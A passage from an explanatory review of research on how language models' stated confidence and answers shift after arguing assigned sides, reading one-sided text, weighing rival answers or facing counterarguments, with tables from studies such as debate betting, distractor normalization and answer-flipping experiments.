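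where the average runs over all the texts the model might have written under that instruction. Strong evidence raises the estimate, and a search that finds only weak evidence should lower it, by amounts that cancel out on average. A model can therefore move a long way on one question without any fault. If its estimates over many questions drift toward whichever side the prompt names, the assignment itself is moving them, and that is an error. (The drift could still improve calibration by luck, if the plain estimates for that side were too low to begin with.)

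### Betting on a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships, with 60 debates in each of four conditions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and the two sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time. After each of its speeches, a model bet from 0 to 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win, and explained the bet in a private scratchpad. The bets were also private in three of the four conditions.

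| Condition | Bet after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so two debaters with the same information should give probabilities of winning that add up to 100%. In a single debate, both could still have had good reason to bet above 75%, because each model bet after writing its latest speech and before seeing its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen go slightly too far in calling this a logical impossibility. But every debate has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning, taken over both sides, is exactly 50% whatever the debaters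 have read. The average bet of 83.3% was therefore 33 points too high. If every bet had been 83.3%, the Brier score would have been 0.36, compared with 0.25 for always betting 50%.

Bets rose by 11 points even in debates between identical copies, where a model has no reason to rate itself the better debater. The clearest evidence comes from the models that were told in the prompt that the odds were even, yet still moved away from 50%. Their opening bets averaged 50.0% partly by luck, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 57%. Nearly all of the later rise came with the rebuttal, and the final increase of 1.3 points could be chance.

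How much of this overconfidence comes from arguing is harder to determine. The models wrote a speech before even their first bet, so we don't know what they would have bet before writing anything. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, close to the models' opening bets against identical copies. The later rises may not come only from the model's own arguments, because each round also added the opponent's arguments to the context.

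Prasad and Nguyen also tried a remedy similar to considering the opposite, telling the models to think through why they would win and why their opponent could win. The average bet then rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The prompt prevented most of the increase but left the bets 20 points too high. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when they actually faced a copy of themselves, was less effective, and bets rose by 6.7 points.

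A debater can expect to win the case for a rate cut and still think a cut unlikely, so a bet on winning is not an estimate of the probability that the motion is true. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), every model argued either side of public-policy questions on request, whatever position it took when no side was assigned. When a user asked for advice instead, the models followed the user's stated preference less closely.

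Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't check the bets against reliable verdicts. Their AI judges disagreed with one another, sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts, and favored the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. These problems don't affect the finding of overall overconfidence, which follows from the arithmetic, but they mean the study can't show whether models bet more on the debates they deserved to win. The debaters, which included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

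### Views after a one-sided essay

Asking a model to write an essay and then give its own view is a closer match to the steelman prompt. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, using a method from psychology for studying cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that it was starting an unrelated task, adding, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia.

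The ratings still shifted toward the side each essay argued. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, ratings after a favorable essay were 2.2 standard deviations above the control ratings, and ratings after an unfavorable one were 1.8 below. These effects are far larger than is typical in people, but the comparison likely overstates the difference. The effects are measured relative to the spread of ratings within a group, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do.

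There is no correct rating of Putin, so the study can't measure calibration. But the ratings do fail the consistency test above, because the average rating changed depending on which side the experimenters chose.

A second study, with 900 runs, tested whether GPT-4o's views shifted more when it seemed to choose its side. In some runs, the researchers told it that it was free to choose, though one kind of essay would be more useful to them. In others, they told it which essay to write. People tend to shift their views when they think they chose freely, and much less when they were ordered to write. GPT-4o also shifted more after the apparent choice, but an order, which is what a steelman prompt amounts to, still produced a shift about three-quarters as large.

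Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to check whether GPT-4o had simply written better ones when it had a choice. Controlling for the ratings barely changed the result. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a functional analog of human selfhood.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, proposed the simpler explanation that all the text in the context influences what the model writes next, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times, in some runs putting the essay into the user's message instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every version. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and presented new data that they say invalidate the critique's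 evidence.

Cummins and colleagues confirmed the basic effect but disputed what it means. They did not repeat the comparison between choosing a side freely and being assigned one, so their experiments don't explain why the shift was larger after a free choice. For people writing prompts, the dispute matters less than the finding both groups share, that a one-sided text moves the model's later answers. Pasting in somebody else's opinion piece can have the same effect as asking for a steelman.

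The result is also relevant to Nemeth's experiments, in which people who heard a devil's advocate defended their original view more. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay even though the conversation contained both the order to write it and a request to disregard it.

### How little it takes, and what kind of text

A few one-sentence arguments can change a model's answers. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote three to seven such arguments for one side of each of 30 historical, political and religious questions, and put them before the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with that side on 3% of the questions without the arguments and 40% with them. When the prompt presented the arguments as points the model had already accepted one by one, it agreed on 57%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also started at 3%, but it reached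 47% with the arguments alone and 43% with the pretended acceptance, so pretending the model had already agreed did not always increase agreement.

None of the five models became more opposed to a side after reading arguments for it. Most answers did not change, and topics with seven arguments did not clearly produce more changes than topics with three. This is weak evidence about the effect of longer lists, because the number of arguments varied only between topics. When asked to confirm the view with a yes or no, the models nearly always declined to take a side, with or without arguments.

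Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied longer exposure in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the same question again. Some models discussed moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, either debating a model that had started from the opposite view or spending ten rounds as the target of persuasion. Others read long texts by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and answered questions on issues such as gun control. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

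| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

These results don't show that argument moves models more than reading does, because the questions differed as well. Geng and colleagues used dilemmas written to avoid an obviously correct answer, and a model may well change its answers to those more easily than to questions about gun control. Some answers would also change if the same question were asked twice. The debaters defended views they already held, so the debate column doesn't measure the effect of an assigned side. The reading column is closer to what happens when a steelman is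 left in the context. Reading generally moved the models toward the politics of the text, although nobody in the conversation was trying to persuade them.

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew surer of winning as they read the other side's speeches, while GPT-5, in the other debates, moved an average of 29 points away from its initial view on a 100-point scale of agreement. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a debater can grow surer of winning while conceding a good deal of substance. The models and topics also differ.

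Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question in the reading material. On a small set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and between 83% and 90% with up to 200 relevant sentences removed. They take this to mean that a text's overall framing affects a model's answers more than its specific information does. But the removed sentences alone also changed 77% to 90% of Grok 4's answers, so this case shows only that either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to change most answers.

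Cisneros-Velarde found that content does matter, since replacing the arguments with ones written for a different question nearly always weakened the effect. The two findings are compatible if a model responds to any text that takes a recognizable position on the question, whether or not the text contains a relevant fact. If so, deleting the false claims from a steelman would not fully undo its influence on the model's next answer.

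### Confidence in the words themselves

These studies all rely on what a model reports when asked. Researchers can also look at the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it generates it. They usually take the logarithm, so a value near zero means the model gave the token a probability close to 1. This measures confidence in the wording, which may have little to do with the probability that a claim is true.

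In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade student essays by playing an advocate, who argued for an essay's strengths, and then a skeptic, who argued for its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini scored the quality of their arguments and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence. The researchers then looked for features of the token probabilities that predicted these scores and flags.

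| Role | Correlation of best feature with quality, in two essay sets | AUROC for serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.38 and 0.32 | 0.85 and 0.76 |
| Skeptic | 0.21 and 0.20 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

*The Confident Liar* (2026), by the same group, gives AUROCs of 0.804 for the supporting role and 0.634 for the critical one. These exactly match the averages of the figures above, so the two papers probably report the same experiment and count as one piece of evidence.

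The token probabilities tracked the quality of support better than the quality of criticism. The skeptic always spoke second, so either its role or the speaking order could explain the difference. Keramati and colleagues also report only the best of many features, which makes all the figures look somewhat better than they would on new essays. The results show how well confidence matches quality, but not whether either role makes a model more confident or how it affects a probability the model gives afterwards. For devil's-advocate prompts, they suggest that confident wording in a critique is a weak indicator of its quality.

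### When to ask for the probability

The obvious precaution is to ask for the probability before the model argues its assigned side, or in a new conversation without the argument. Telling the model to disregard the steelman is a poor substitute, given what happened with GPT-4o.

Asking for the model's confidence first and then continuing in the same conversation has a drawback, because the first number stays in the context. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where copies of a model discussed whether sources supported various claims, second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with correctness. Some of that consistency would appear anyway, since the same claims look easy or hard in both rounds. But a model that gives 15% both before and after arguing for a cut may have reconsidered and kept its view, or may have just repeated itself. In *CRAwDAD*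 (2025), models defending their own answers did not lower their confidence after criticism.

A new conversation also loses any useful points the steelman contained. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, hiding the earlier rounds from the agents lowered their accuracy on one dataset from 83.6% to 78.8%. A reasonable compromise is to check the steelman's claims, keep only the points that are new, true and relevant, restate them neutrally, and add them to the plain question in a new conversation. Unless the user also looks for points on the other side, the facts will be accurate but one-sided.

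None of the experiments above shows whether this improves calibration. Geng and colleagues made nearly the right comparison, between answers with and without the accumulated text, but their questions had no correct answers. Prasad and Nguyen did not collect a bet before the first speech. A better test would use questions with known outcomes and ask the model for a probability in four separate conversations: with no added material, after a steelman for, after a steelman against, and with only the checked facts. If the same model gives a cut 40% after arguing for it and 10% after arguing against it, the 30-point gap measures how much the assigned side changes its estimate. The Brier scores would show which way of asking produced the most accurate probabilities.

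## How considering other answers changes stated confidence

Arguing for one assigned answer tends to pull a model's estimate toward that answer. Prompts that make a model consider several answers without committing to any have produced better results, which are the strongest evidence that this kind of prompting can improve calibration. Most of these prompts lower confidence, so how much they help depends on how overconfident the model already is.

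### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found that the eleven models they tested were 9 points too confident on average, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. To vary only difficulty, the researchers wrote a test called LifeEval. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess.

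With a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Nearly all of them were also underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

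Lowering the stated confidence in every answer by ten points would therefore reduce the error on the hardest LifeEval questions from 24.6 points to 14.6, but increase it on the easiest from 11.5 to 21.5.

Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B for several guesses with a probability for each, instead of one answer and one probability. Its expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) on expert-level physics fell from 0.470 to 0.264. On college biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.108. Asking for confidence without an answer gave an even higher ECE there, 0.171. GPT-4o gained little from listing guesses, and its ECE on expert-level physics went from 0.434 to 0.443. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, reports similarly mixed results from earlier work on GPT-4, where listing four candidate answers lowered ECE on two sets of questions and raised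 it on a third.

### A case for every candidate

A model can easily produce a list of guesses without seriously considering the lower-ranked ones. *Think Twice Before Assure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method intended to make the model compare the answers properly.

1. For each candidate answer, tell the model that this is the answer and ask it to justify it.
2. Put all the justifications into one new prompt and ask for the best guesses, with a probability for each.
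3. Repeat with the justifications in a different order and average the probabilities.

In effect, the model writes a short steelman of every candidate answer before rating any of them. The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. They reported only discrimination, which the table gives as AUROC.

| Questions | List of guesses | Every answer justified | Every answer justified, order not shuffled |
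|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative? | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.759 |
| Product reviews: positive or negative? | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.717 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.636 | 0.779 | 0.706 |
| The same, with misleading wording (HANS) | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.607 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.694 | 0.835 | 0.803 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.804 |

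Discrimination improved on all six sets, so the method did more than lower the model's confidence. The improvement seems to come from the content of the justifications. When Li and colleagues replaced them with ordinary explanations, which the model wrote while working out its own answer, AUROC fell to 0.671 on SNLI and 0.537 on HANS, about the same as with the list of guesses.

Anyone who tries this by hand without shuffling the justifications risks making discrimination worse. The last column shows that, on both sets of reviews, discrimination without shuffling was worse than with no justifications at all, so the harm from their order can outweigh their benefit. Averaging also explains part of the method's success. A rival method that averaged the results from several rewordings of the prompt, with no justifications, did better on HANS (0.719) and PIQA (0.879). On product reviews, the only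 set on which the researchers also tested GPT-4, justifying every answer barely helped that model (0.808 to 0.810).

This study reports no ECE or Brier scores, so we can't tell whether the probabilities became more accurate. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) does report ECE, with what look like the largest improvements of all. It tested six models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose because they are hard for leading models. Each model first answered without help, then saw the same question with four options, made up of the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had written.

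| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with options | ECE alone | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Most of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from about 80% without the options to 77% with them, and GPT-4o mini's fell by about four points. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't ensure that the list includes it, so the benefit would be much smaller in ordinary use. The options also led GPT-4o to miss 137 questions that it had answered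 correctly without them, compared with 1,569 that it newly got right. Chhikara reports no Brier score or AUROC.

### Rating rivals one at a time

The most carefully tested method does not give the model the right answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) start from a weakness they call suggestibility. When a model has no information about a claim, seeing the claim in the prompt seems to make it more believable. For example, a model that knows nothing about an actor may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, though both can't be true.

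Their remedy is to measure this effect and divide it out. The model first answers the question. It then produces rival answers, called distractors, and rates each one in a separate prompt. Write $c_0$ for its confidence in its own answer and $c_j$ for its confidence in rival $j$. The corrected confidence is

$$\tilde{c}_0 = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\right)}.$$

The weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a small separate language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The weight is low when a rival answer repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the original answer.

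Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to a birth year of 1980, 0.7 to 1982 and 0.4 to 1990. All three contradict one another, so every weight is 1 and the total is 2.0. The confidence in 1980 falls to 0.9/2.0 = 0.45, and the other two fall to 0.35 and 0.20. If the second claim were "in the early 1980s", it would not contradict 1980, so its weight should be 0. The total would then be 1.3, and the confidence in 1980 would fall only to 0.69.

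The maximum in the formula prevents it from raising ratings that total less than 1. If the three ratings were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.8 would raise the first to 0.75. But a low total may mean that the right answer is missing from the list, so the formula keeps the first rating at 0.6.

Dividing a model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence across that answer and the rivals can improve discrimination as well as lower confidence. For example, a model might answer two questions with 0.9 confidence each. If it gives the rivals 0.7 and 0.4 on the first question and 0.05 each on the second, the corrected ratings are 0.45 and 0.9. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the total tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong.

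Their full method also averages the corrected confidence with self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with the first. The table shows the two steps separately because only normalization involves rating other answers. TriviaQA is an easier set of trivia questions. Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

| Model and questions | Plain confidence | Normalized | Normalized and averaged with self-consistency |
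|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.242 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.190 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.155 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.383 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.164 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.179 / 0.835 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.549 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.222 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.183 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.393 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.199 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.174 / 0.762 |
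| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.433 / 0.431 / 0.625 | 0.191 / 0.263 / 0.681 | 0.076 / 0.202 / 0.767 |

Normalization alone improved all three measures in every row without changing the model's answers, which is much better evidence than a fall in ECE that comes with higher accuracy. The "plain confidence" here is the token probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, not a number the model writes down. The researchers repeated the TriviaQA test with written percentages and found a similar gain. For Qwen3-8B, normalization lowered the Brier score from 0.304 to 0.225 and raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.870.

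The model has to rate each answer in a separate prompt, because if it sees them all at once, it can make its ratings add up to 100% and hide the inconsistency that the method relies on. When Qwen3-8B listed ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply, its AUROC was only 0.604.

### What a case for only one side does

In all these methods, every candidate gets the same treatment. A devil's-advocate prompt gives a case to just one.

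Suppose a model would rate three mutually exclusive answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, and that reading a case for an answer multiplies its rating by 1.5, however weak the case. If all three answers get a case, the ratings become 90%, 45% and 15%, and dividing by their total of 150% restores the original figures. If only the second answer gets a case, the ratings become 60%, 45% and 10%, and dividing by their total of 115% gives 52%, 39% and 9%. The second answer gains nine points because it was the only one the model was asked to argue for.

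The bias cancels exactly only if every case boosts confidence equally. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that the bias is about equal for closely related claims, which seems reasonable for two birth years but less so for two economic forecasts. Some differences are useful, because writing out the cases should show when the model has real evidence for one answer and only padding for the others.

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. In one variation, they showed the model a single justification at a time, asked for probabilities, and averaged the results, so each prompt was one-sided but the set was balanced. AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.685 on SNLI and from 0.699 to 0.541 on HANS. It hardly changed on the two sets of common-sense questions. On SNLI and CommonsenseQA, the researchers also varied how many answers got a justification, and more justifications worked better. These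 results suggest that averaging over one-sided prompts often doesn't fully replace showing the model the competing justifications together.

None of these experiments included an ordinary devil's-advocate prompt. The balanced version would be easy to set up for a question with two answers, like the one about the interest rate. Researchers would show the model a case for a cut and a case for no cut, of similar length, in both orders.

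### Bad rivals, easy questions and open-ended answers

The quality of the alternative answers matters a great deal. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the weights, normalization gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358 on TriviaQA, worse than the 0.240 it had with no correction. In one of their examples, the model was asked for a false alternative to a claim about an actress's role in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. It produced the same claim with the title misspelled and gave it a confidence of 0.81. Without the weights, normalization counts such a copy as a competing answer and lowers the original claim's confidence.

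A model can also be so suggestible that its ratings carry almost no information. One SimpleQA question asks how many years a man served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered two. When asked about each number from one to ten separately, it gave 100% confidence to eight of them and 80% to the other two. Normalization correctly reduced its confidence in "two" to 10%, but it would have done the same to the right answer, three.

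That example comes from the text-only version of the method, which an ordinary user could try because it doesn't need token probabilities. On SimpleQA, this version gave GPT-4.1 a Brier score of 0.270, worse than always saying 50%, and an AUROC of 0.607. The version that uses token probabilities did much better, at 0.222 and 0.729, so much of the benefit depends on data that a chat window doesn't show.

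Normalization can make a model underconfident when it is right. Qwen3-8B answered that a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept a gun in her cello case, which is nearly the reference answer, "a machine gun". But it also gave confidence of at least 0.99 to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles, so normalization cut its confidence in the gun to 0.17. The formula lowers confidence whenever the total exceeds 1, which happened on many correctly answered questions.

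All of these methods need a set of answers of which only one can be true. "Will the bank cut its rate?" has such a set, but "Why did the bank hold its rate?" doesn't, because several reasons can be true at once. Dividing by the total would then penalize a model for recognizing more than one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin split biographies into single claims and generated rivals for each. This improved on plain confidence, but for Qwen3-8B it separated true claims from false ones less well than self-consistency did (AUROC 0.681 against 0.771). A steelman essay is harder still, since its main claims are often judgments with no obvious list of alternatives.

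Spreading confidence out can also make a model less responsive to evidence. Jhang tested 15 model set-ups, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model rated how likely a statement was, before and after reading a sentence that should raise or lower the probability. It gave either one probability or five weighted probabilities, which Jhang averaged. With five, the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% fell in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but in most set-ups the estimates also moved less in the right direction after the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. This shows that avoiding extreme numbers isn't an improvement in itself. The study is only indirect evidence about the other methods, because the five numbers were estimates of a single probability, not ratings of rival answers, and the statements had no known true probability.

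### Whose answer it is, and how the researcher asks

A model's own answer has an advantage over the alternatives because models are more confident in an option when it appears in their own message than when it appears in the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each of the four options from multiple-choice questions in one message or the other and asked six open models how likely the option was to be correct. The average difference in confidence was 15.8 points when the researchers read it from token probabilities, 18.1 when the model wrote a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

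The four options exclude one another, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared in the model's own message, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message removes much of the excess, but far from all of it. The wording may account for some of the difference, since at least one version of the prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The researchers found the extra confidence on right and wrong options alike, so moving the answer mainly improves calibration and may do little for discrimination.

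This creates a problem for the prompt "argue against your answer". Both the original answer and the argument against it are then in the model's own messages, and either could benefit from that. Quoting both in a user message in a new conversation would put them on an equal footing. A one-sided text would still sway the model, though, since GPT-4o's views of Putin shifted even when the essay came from the user.

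In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, stated confidence and grading fixed for five open models on four question sets. They changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probability. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

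They also gave the model answers and asked it to rate its confidence in each. On average, the standard correct answer was rated 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It was rated lower in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Counting ties as half, the model ranked the correct answer higher 55% of the time, barely better than chance. On TriviaQA, the ratings for two correct ways of writing the same answer differed by 0.114. The wording of an answer can therefore affect its rating more than whether it is true, which is a problem for any method that compares ratings of competing answers.

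*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It traces much of the overconfidence in the models it studied to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. Not all the evidence supports this explanation. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found stated confidence largely independent of the answer, and another that found it more informative than token probabilities.

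A test of a devil's-advocate prompt needs to keep the wording of the final confidence question and the position of the answer the same with and without the prompt. Otherwise, a change in calibration may come from the new format. For the same reason, comparing an ECE of 0.09 in one of these studies with 0.17 in another doesn't show which method is better.

### Models that consider alternatives without being told to

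Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they often propose other answers, check them and return to an earlier one. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. But the two groups contained different models, which could differ in many ways besides the chain of thought.

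Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, matched six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base or from the same family. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.129 and a version trained to reason had 0.042, though their accuracy was nearly the same (71.8% and 72.7%). Two of the reasoning models have identical scores on every set of questions in the published tables, which looks like a copying error, so six of the 36 comparisons are doubtful.

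The researchers then tested which part of the reasoning was responsible. They had GPT-4.1 edit the Qwen-based reasoning model's chains of thought, then asked the Qwen-based model again for its answer and confidence.

| What the model read before answering (TriviaQA) | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Reasoning without its assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
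| Reasoning without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

The row with only the supporting steps matters most here. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking left a one-sided case for the answer. The model was right just as often, but its ECE was as bad as with no reasoning, and its discrimination fell as well. Part of this may come from other losses, since an edited chain is shorter and probably contains fewer hedges. But removing only the hedges improved discrimination, so losing them can't explain the whole effect. Explicit reflection on confidence made little difference, which suggests asking a model to think about other answers rather than about how sure it is.

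Ordinary models can learn this kind of reasoning from a prompt. When Yoon and colleagues included three examples of it, calibration and discrimination improved for all three models they tested. GLM-4 improved the most. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%.

A reasoning model chooses which alternatives to examine and may drop one after a sentence, whereas a model playing devil's advocate has to keep defending its assigned side. Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration did not reliably improve when they made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning. If a model has already weighed the main alternatives, telling it to argue for one of them may therefore do little except bias it toward that side.

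## Whether a counterargument corrects answers or overturns good ones

Suppose a model has answered "no cut" to the interest-rate question and then reads a case for a cut. It should keep its answer if "no cut" is right, and switch if "no cut" is wrong and the case explains why. A fair test has to measure both behaviors, because always switching would overturn right answers and never switching would leave wrong ones uncorrected. The hold rate is the share of right answers that a model keeps after reading an argument for a wrong one, which is 100% minus the flip rate. The yield rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading an argument for the right one.

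### How easily models give up right answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured flip rates using arguments they knew were wrong. They told a model to write one, three, five or ten sentences in favor of a wrong option on a multiple-choice question. The same model then answered the question normally in a new session. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again. The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. They switched reasoning modes off for all seven models.

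| Model | Flip rate, author not named | Flip rate, model told it wrote the argument | Change from one sentence to ten (author not named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | −3.4 |

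The counterargument's length mattered little on average. One sentence flipped 48.4% of right answers and ten sentences flipped 50.2%, and only the two smaller Qwen models flipped reliably more often with longer arguments. Much of the effect may therefore come from the challenge itself rather than its reasoning. Content still matters somewhat, since flip rates by subject ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the sum, to 80.8% in moral disputes. The models also hedged more in their first answers to questions where they later flipped, so some of the flipping may reflect real doubt.

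When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the model being challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12%. A model's willingness to argue for a wrong answer poorly predicted whether it would resist such an argument. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41% of the requests to defend a wrong option, more than any other model, but changed its answer in response to nearly every argument it did write.

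Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average. This adds to the problem with "argue against your answer" prompts, where the model writes both the answer and the counterargument. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the test with the same step copied into a user message, a tool's output or a memory record. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the model explicitly rejected the step 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the best of these placements. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. Each combination used only 30 problems, and part of the gain came from setting the claim apart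 from the rest of the text. Still, both experiments suggest that models check a claim less carefully when they take it to be their own.

*Who Flips?* tests only whether counterarguments overturn good answers, not whether they correct bad ones, because every first answer was right and every argument was wrong. A model that ignored all criticism would have received the best possible score, 0%.

### Holding and yielding together

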